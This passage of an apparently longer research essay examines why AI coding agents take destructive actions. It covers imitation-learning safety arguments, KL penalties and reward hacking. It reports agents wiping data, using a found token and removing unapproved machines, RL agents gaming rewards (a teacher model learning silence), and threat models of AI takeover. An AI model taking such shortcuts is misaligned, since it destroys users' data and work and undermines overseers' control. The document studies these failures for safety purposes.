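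Plaut also raises the possibility that the helpfulness training didn't work well. The models were also small, and DPO on fixed transcripts can't reproduce the way RL makes a rare shortcut common. Plaut cites a study of search agents by Zhan and colleagues (2025) in which training for helpfulness did reduce safety, though safety there meant refusing harmful requests.

The trained models never learned to be both safe and helpful. Across training methods, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Training on both scores at once showed the same trade-off. Yet the data included runs in which an agent gathered information before acting, which usually earned full marks on both. In coding, this would mean listing a folder's contents before emptying it. The small models may have lacked the skill to use this approach reliably, or may have seen too few examples of it.

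### More RL doesn't always go with less caution

Plaut also scored released models that the experiment didn't train. All 19 open models did poorly on safety because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for more information. Their developers had already put them all through post-training. Without base models for comparison, we can't tell whether post-training caused this behavior or failed to remove it.

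OpenAI's models complicate the task-pressure explanation. If RL in general made agents reckless, GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with RL to reason before it answers, should have scored lower for safety than GPT-4.1. With one of the two evaluators, it scored much higher for safety (2.62 versus 1.77) and only slightly lower for helpfulness (2.49 versus 2.60).

Reasoning may account for part of the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models scored at least slightly higher on both safety and helpfulness when they reasoned first. For the 8-billion-parameter version, safety rose from 1.55 to 1.74 and helpfulness from 2.26 to 2.67. But the gain in safety is much smaller than the gap between the two GPT models, so OpenAI's other training probably mattered too.

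After GPT-5, the safety score fell to 2.51 for GPT-5.1 and 2.40 for GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's Codex models improved on the overwrite test over the same generations. The two results come from different versions of the models, and the declines are small enough to be noise. But a developer who looked only at the overwrite test would miss a decline in other kinds of caution.

### Which experiments isolate RL?

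Neither Dixit's experiment nor Plaut's separates the effect of RL from that of imitating agent transcripts. Dixit used imitation as a stand-in for RL. Plaut ranked transcripts by score, which is closer to using a reward, but the models still learned only from runs produced by other models, some of which had been trained with RL.

Plaut's safety training and helpfulness training drew on the same collection of runs, so the large difference between the resulting models must come mainly from which runs scored higher. A developer can therefore change how careful an agent is by changing what is scored.

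OpenAI's training with a simulated user was RL, but OpenAI hasn't published a matching model trained without it. Shen's experiment with the limit on requests best isolates the effect of RL. The model learned only from its own attempts during RL, so imitation of other agents can't explain why its violations increased. Adding a penalty eliminated the violations, so RL by itself can't explain the increase either.

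Shen counted broken limits, though, not deletions. Li and Shi's count of harmful commands comes closer to destructive actions, but some of the improvement they found may come from imitating the scripted examples they added early in training. Their rules also flagged commands by type, so the count may include reasonable commands, such as `rm -rf` on a folder of temporary files.

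## What do destructive agents show about the human-level ceiling argument?

The human-level ceiling argument applies to systems that imitate people, and coding agents only partly do. Whether a wiped database is evidence against the argument therefore depends on what led the agent to wipe it.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, set out a version of the argument that concerns human extinction, not lost files. It goes roughly like this:

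1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate them well.
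5. So an advanced imitator very probably won't cause extinction in this way.

One objection to the first step is that nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. That makes the second step a guess about human nature, though a plausible one. Deletions are different because developers have always been able to wipe the systems they work on, so there is plenty of evidence of how they use that power.

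Deletions are harder to recognise as bad imitation than an AI system seizing control of the world would be. A single takeover would show that the system wasn't behaving like a person, but people also delete the wrong folder, so we can only tell that a model does it too often by comparing its rate with theirs. Even a hundredfold difference in rates would barely affect the average training loss.

That weakens the fourth step, because a model can imitate well on average but badly in the situations that matter. It does little to weaken the conclusion about extinction, though. One wrong token can empty a disk, while taking control of humanity would require a long series of unusual actions that all worked. If an imitator had an independent 1% chance of making each of ten necessary errors, the chance of it making all ten would be one in 10²⁰. Real errors can lead to further errors, but they still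 wouldn't be coordinated toward a goal.

Cohen and Hutter also reply to a scenario from the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator treats its own recent actions as the start of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. They answer that a human author couldn't write a plan that actually takes over the world, so an imitation of that author couldn't either. This reply doesn't rule out deletions, because a human author can easily write a command that wipes a server.

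### Is perfect planning simpler than human planning?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions will probably learn an approximation of human planning. People plan only so far ahead, and there may be a limit to how much they value any outcome. The model might learn the planning without these limits. It could then have reasons, which the people it imitates lack, to gather power and resources.

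In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator that favours simple explanations might then explain some human actions as optimal, and act optimally itself in similar situations. For many goals, the optimal strategy would include taking control of humanity to prevent interference.

Their first reply is that no human has ever behaved optimally in that sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but is clearly not trying to take over the world to guarantee the result. Their second reply is that an imitator has to fit all of its data. Even if people acted optimally in a few contexts, "like a human, but optimally in these contexts" would be a strangely complicated explanation of the whole dataset.

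They also consider whether an imitator could learn a wrong explanation because it closely resembles the right one. Training favors explanations that fit the data better, so if a small change would improve the fit, an advanced algorithm will probably make it.

These replies seem right about world takeover, at least for a fully trained imitator. A neural network might learn to plan before it learns how limited human planning is, but developers don't normally let a partly trained model run commands.

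The replies are less convincing for small shortcuts, because human and optimal behaviour are harder to tell apart there than when the optimal behaviour is to conquer the world. When cleaning up a project, for example, "remove whatever is in the way" is a simpler rule than "remove whatever is in the way unless somebody might need it". In most scripts both rules lead to the same command, such as emptying a build folder, because nobody needs the files. An imitator could therefore learn the simpler rule and still fit nearly all of its data.

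Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters. He noted that mistakes in imitating a human may be relatively harmless, but the deletions are a reason to doubt this wherever an agent can do something irreversible. He also noted that a person may know things about the situation that the imitator doesn't. This makes the problem worse, since a developer's reason for deleting a folder often isn't in the record.

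### A ceiling on the kind of act, or a limit on its rate?

The ceiling argument can support two conclusions. The first is that an imitator won't do anything that no human would do. The second is that an imitator won't do harmful things more often than its demonstrators would in the same situations.

Deleting a database doesn't exceed the human-level ceiling on the kinds of actions an imitator takes, because humans delete databases too. A GitLab engineer, for example, emptied the data folder on the wrong server while trying to fix a different problem. A careless or impatient person could also have used a token found in an unrelated file, or removed three other machines because the approved ones were missing. The ceiling is even higher for a base model, because it imitates roughly everyone who has put text online, including people who destroy data on purpose.

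If agents took destructive actions far more often than humans do, that would be evidence against a human-level limit on the rate of such actions. The limit on rate matters more than the limit on kind when deciding whether to give an agent full access to a computer. People sometimes wipe servers, but an agent that did so every day would be far more dangerous than any developer. To conclude that an agent is about as safe as a human, we therefore need to know both that it won't do what no human would do and that it won't take destructive actions much more often than humans do.

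*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source, and that imitators usually surpass people by acting faster and more reliably. A faster agent would have more accidents per day without being a worse imitator, so the relevant rate is accidents per situation. Nobody knows whether today's agents exceed the human rate without a comparison of agents and developers blocked at the same steps.

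The two conclusions are not completely separate, because never doing something is a rate of zero. If humans never do something and an imitator does it in 1% of runs, the Hellinger distance between them can be as small as 0.1. That is only slightly more than the distance between a 1% and a 0.01% rate of destruction, which is 0.09. A measure of imitation loose enough to allow too many deletions will therefore also allow some acts that no human would commit. Cohen and Hutter's case against extinction depends on the imitator's errors having no reason to lead toward extinction, not on the errors being small.

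### An imitator that hands over when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues designed the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to keep unlikely events unlikely even when a mistake can't be undone. It holds several models of the demonstrator that are still plausible given the data, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

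Suppose three plausible models of a developer disagree about what she would do with an old folder (the figures are invented):

| | Delete it | List its contents | Move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Model B | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Model C | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Imitator acts by itself | 1% | 60% | 9% |

The bottom row adds up to 70%, so the imitator asks the developer the other 30% of the time. If even one plausible model predicts that she rarely deletes such folders, the imitator almost never deletes them without asking.

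The imitator ignores models that are too implausible, with the cutoff set by a parameter α. With probability at least 1 − α/w, it never ignores the true model, where w is the weight it gave that model at the start. As long as it doesn't ignore the true model, it never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities that it asks the demonstrator is finite, so it asks less and less, though it may never stop.

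The paper illustrates this with an imitator at a travel agency that learns which restaurants to recommend to three fussy clients. Over 20 simulations, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, and no client left. Only about 12,300 of those steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of recommendations.

The main theorem covers events over a whole run. If an event is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts, it will also be unlikely when the imitator acts, even if the imitator starts out knowing nothing. But the threshold is extremely low. For a run of 500 steps with two possible actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the bound on the imitator's probability falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than about one in 10²⁷⁰⁰. The theorem is therefore useful for things a demonstrator would essentially never do,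 but it gives no guarantee about ordinary deletions.

The definition of the imitator gives a much tighter limit once it rarely needs to ask the demonstrator. If it asks with probability θ at some step, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. If θ stays at or below 0.1% for 500 steps, no outcome is more than 1.001⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.65, times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator. This would limit how often an experienced imitator acts destructively, as well as the kinds of destructive act it could take.

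These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The true demonstrator has to be among the models the imitator considers, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic. Someone has to choose α well without knowing w, and the paper offers no general way to estimate it. The results about whole runs require the environment and the demonstrator to respond the same way regardless of who chose an action. The demonstrator also has to be available whenever the imitator queries it.

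The theory also assumes that the demonstrator's choices depend only on the recorded history and chance. This assumption fails if a developer knows that `data_old` is a spare copy but the record doesn't show it. If developers delete such folders 90% of the time in the records, every plausible model may predict deletion with 90% probability. The imitator then won't ask, even if it can't tell whether the deletion is safe, because it asks only when plausible models disagree about what the developer would do.

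Later work deals with the second kind of uncertainty more directly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful, because most algorithms learn by trying everything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can learn to earn high reward in an environment with irreversible actions while asking a mentor for help less and less often. The agent has to transfer what it learns between similar situations. On a real computer, that could go wrong with the Windows junctions that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to live files.

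### What each cause would mean for the argument

If an agent deletes files as often as developers would in its place, its deletions are not evidence against the ceiling argument. The agent would be imitating people accurately, including their mistakes, and reducing deletions would require better demonstrators or tighter permissions.

If imitation error caused the deletions, they count against the assumption that today's systems imitate people well, and possibly against the limit on rate. Cohen and Hutter's claim is about advanced imitators, so a defender can answer that better ones will make fewer such errors. That is a reasonable answer for slips such as a stray `~/`, but not for errors that come from missing information, which remain even when a model predicts the records as well as possible.

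If task pressure caused the deletions, we can learn little from them about imitators, but they do show that the human-level ceiling argument doesn't apply to the agents people use. Cohen and Hutter themselves contrast imitators with RL agents trained to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They worry mainly about agents that plan over the long term, and a coding agent rewarded at the end of one session is a milder case. But their argument gives users no reassurance about a model that later training has moved away from human behaviour.

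The argument also fails to cover a model fine-tuned on the transcripts of an RL-trained agent, because that model's demonstrator isn't human.

Most coding agents are first trained to imitate people and then trained with RL, so the argument might still partly apply if RL doesn't change them too much. Developers have a standard tool for limiting that change.

### A small departure can be enough

The tool is a penalty for departing from the base model, or from whichever model RL started with. Training then maximises:

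average reward − β × KL(agent, base model)

Here β sets the size of the penalty per nat of KL divergence. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that this penalty is usual when a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward. He adds that developers' practices differ when the reward comes from a check such as a test, as it often does in coding. A user therefore can't assume that a particular coding agent was trained with a strong penalty, or any at all.

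Even a small divergence leaves room for a dramatic change in one action. Suppose the base model carries out some destructive act in one run in a million, and the agent does so in one run in two. If the agent's behaviour is otherwise the same, the divergence is:

0.5 ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999999) ≈ 6.2 nats

Over a run of 10,000 tokens, this averages about 0.0006 nats per token. A developer watching the average could easily miss it, because the agent would still write nearly every token as the base model would.

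The cost is lower if the base model already makes the mistake more often:

| Base model's rate | Cost of raising it to one in two |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 nats |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.2 nats |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9.7 nats |
| Never | Infinite |

An imitation error that makes an act more likely in the base model makes it easier for RL to turn the act into a habit. RL can amplify any act with a nonzero probability, and language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero.

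Whether training makes a rare action common depends on β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model. Suppose an agent at a blocked step gets a reward of 1 if it deletes a folder and 0 if it asks. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of deletion by e^(1/β). A one-in-a-million probability of deletion then rises to about 2% when β is 0.1, and to 99.8% when β is 0.05. A developer who halves β to help the agent learn faster can therefore make deletion almost certain.

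### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this kind of penalty becomes unreliable when the base model only approximates the people whose behavior the agent should stay close to. They point out that even if an agent stays close to a base model that imitates a trusted person well, the agent can be infinitely far from that person. For example, if the person never does something and the base model does it once in a million runs, an agent that does it half the time has a divergence of 6.2 nats from the base model and an infinite divergence from the person.

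Their theory uses an idealised imitator that considers every explanation of a person's behaviour that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to shorter ones. One explanation is that the person behaves normally until some new event happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. It predicts the same behaviour before the event as the ordinary explanation does, so data from before the event can't lower its relative weight. It has less weight only because it is longer. If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the explanation has about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight, and an agent that switches to it diverges from the imitator by about 14 nats. More data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

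An experiment tested part of this idea on a real model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. An empty reply from the student earned a neutral 0.5, and with 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. The first few silences used much of the budget, but continuing the pattern after that used very little. With 10 nats, the agent also shifted toward silence but succeeded only some of the time.

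GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Raising the probability of a deletion from one in a million to one in two would have taken less than 10 nats.

The researchers also lengthened the agents' conversations without raising the total budget, which reduced the divergence per token. The agents were silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. The researchers conclude that developers should focus on total divergence rather than the average per token. For the same reason, an average of 0.0006 nats per token isn't reassuring.

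The experiment tested one task with one base model, and a teacher staying silent is very different from an agent wiping a database. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem. It supports the narrower claim that RL can find a simple behaviour to which the base model assigns a low probability, and then keep to it with little penalty for departing from the base model.

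### A more cautious base model

Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the ordinary base model with an imitator that asks for help. This imitator underestimates the probability of every action, so an agent that stays within a given KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the true demonstrator, as long as the demonstrator remains among the plausible models. Under that condition, the agent can't take any action that the demonstrator would never take.

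Penalizing an agent for diverging from a perfect imitation of a human would limit it to the kinds of mistakes humans make, but not to how often humans make them. Suppose careful developers wipe the wrong folder in one run in 10,000. An agent could do it in half its runs and still have a KL divergence of only 3.9 nats from those developers. The penalty would discourage the agent from making rare human mistakes more often, but wouldn't rule it out.

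A cap on how much more likely any run can become would limit the rate of destructive actions. Quantilization, a related method that the paper mentions, does roughly this. In its simplest form, it picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of what the base model might do, so no run becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. A one-in-a-million deletion could rise to at most one in 10,000. But a deletion that the base model already makes in 1% of runs could become certain, so the cap works only if the imitation was already good.

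Nobody knows how to compute the cautious base model for a large language model, and the agent would sometimes refuse to act until a human helped. In a discussion also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that the approach stops working when people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. One argued that a reward for reaching a good result can remain sensible even when the steps look nothing like a human's.

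Later research on penalties has mostly refined the same trade-off. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong penalty keeps the agent near the level of a mediocre starting model, while a weak one lets it exploit mistakes in the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by steering training towards solutions where the reward is more likely to be accurate.

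The kind of error in the reward matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can work well when very large errors are extremely rare. When they are more common, an agent can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. A test with a maximum reward of 1 rules out arbitrarily high reward, but an agent can still earn that 1 by deleting a folder to pass.

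*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty, and that the constraint applies however developers trained the agent. For example, a sandbox protects a home directory from both a mistake by an agent trained to imitate humans and a shortcut by an RL agent, so its protection doesn't depend on the agent being humanlike.
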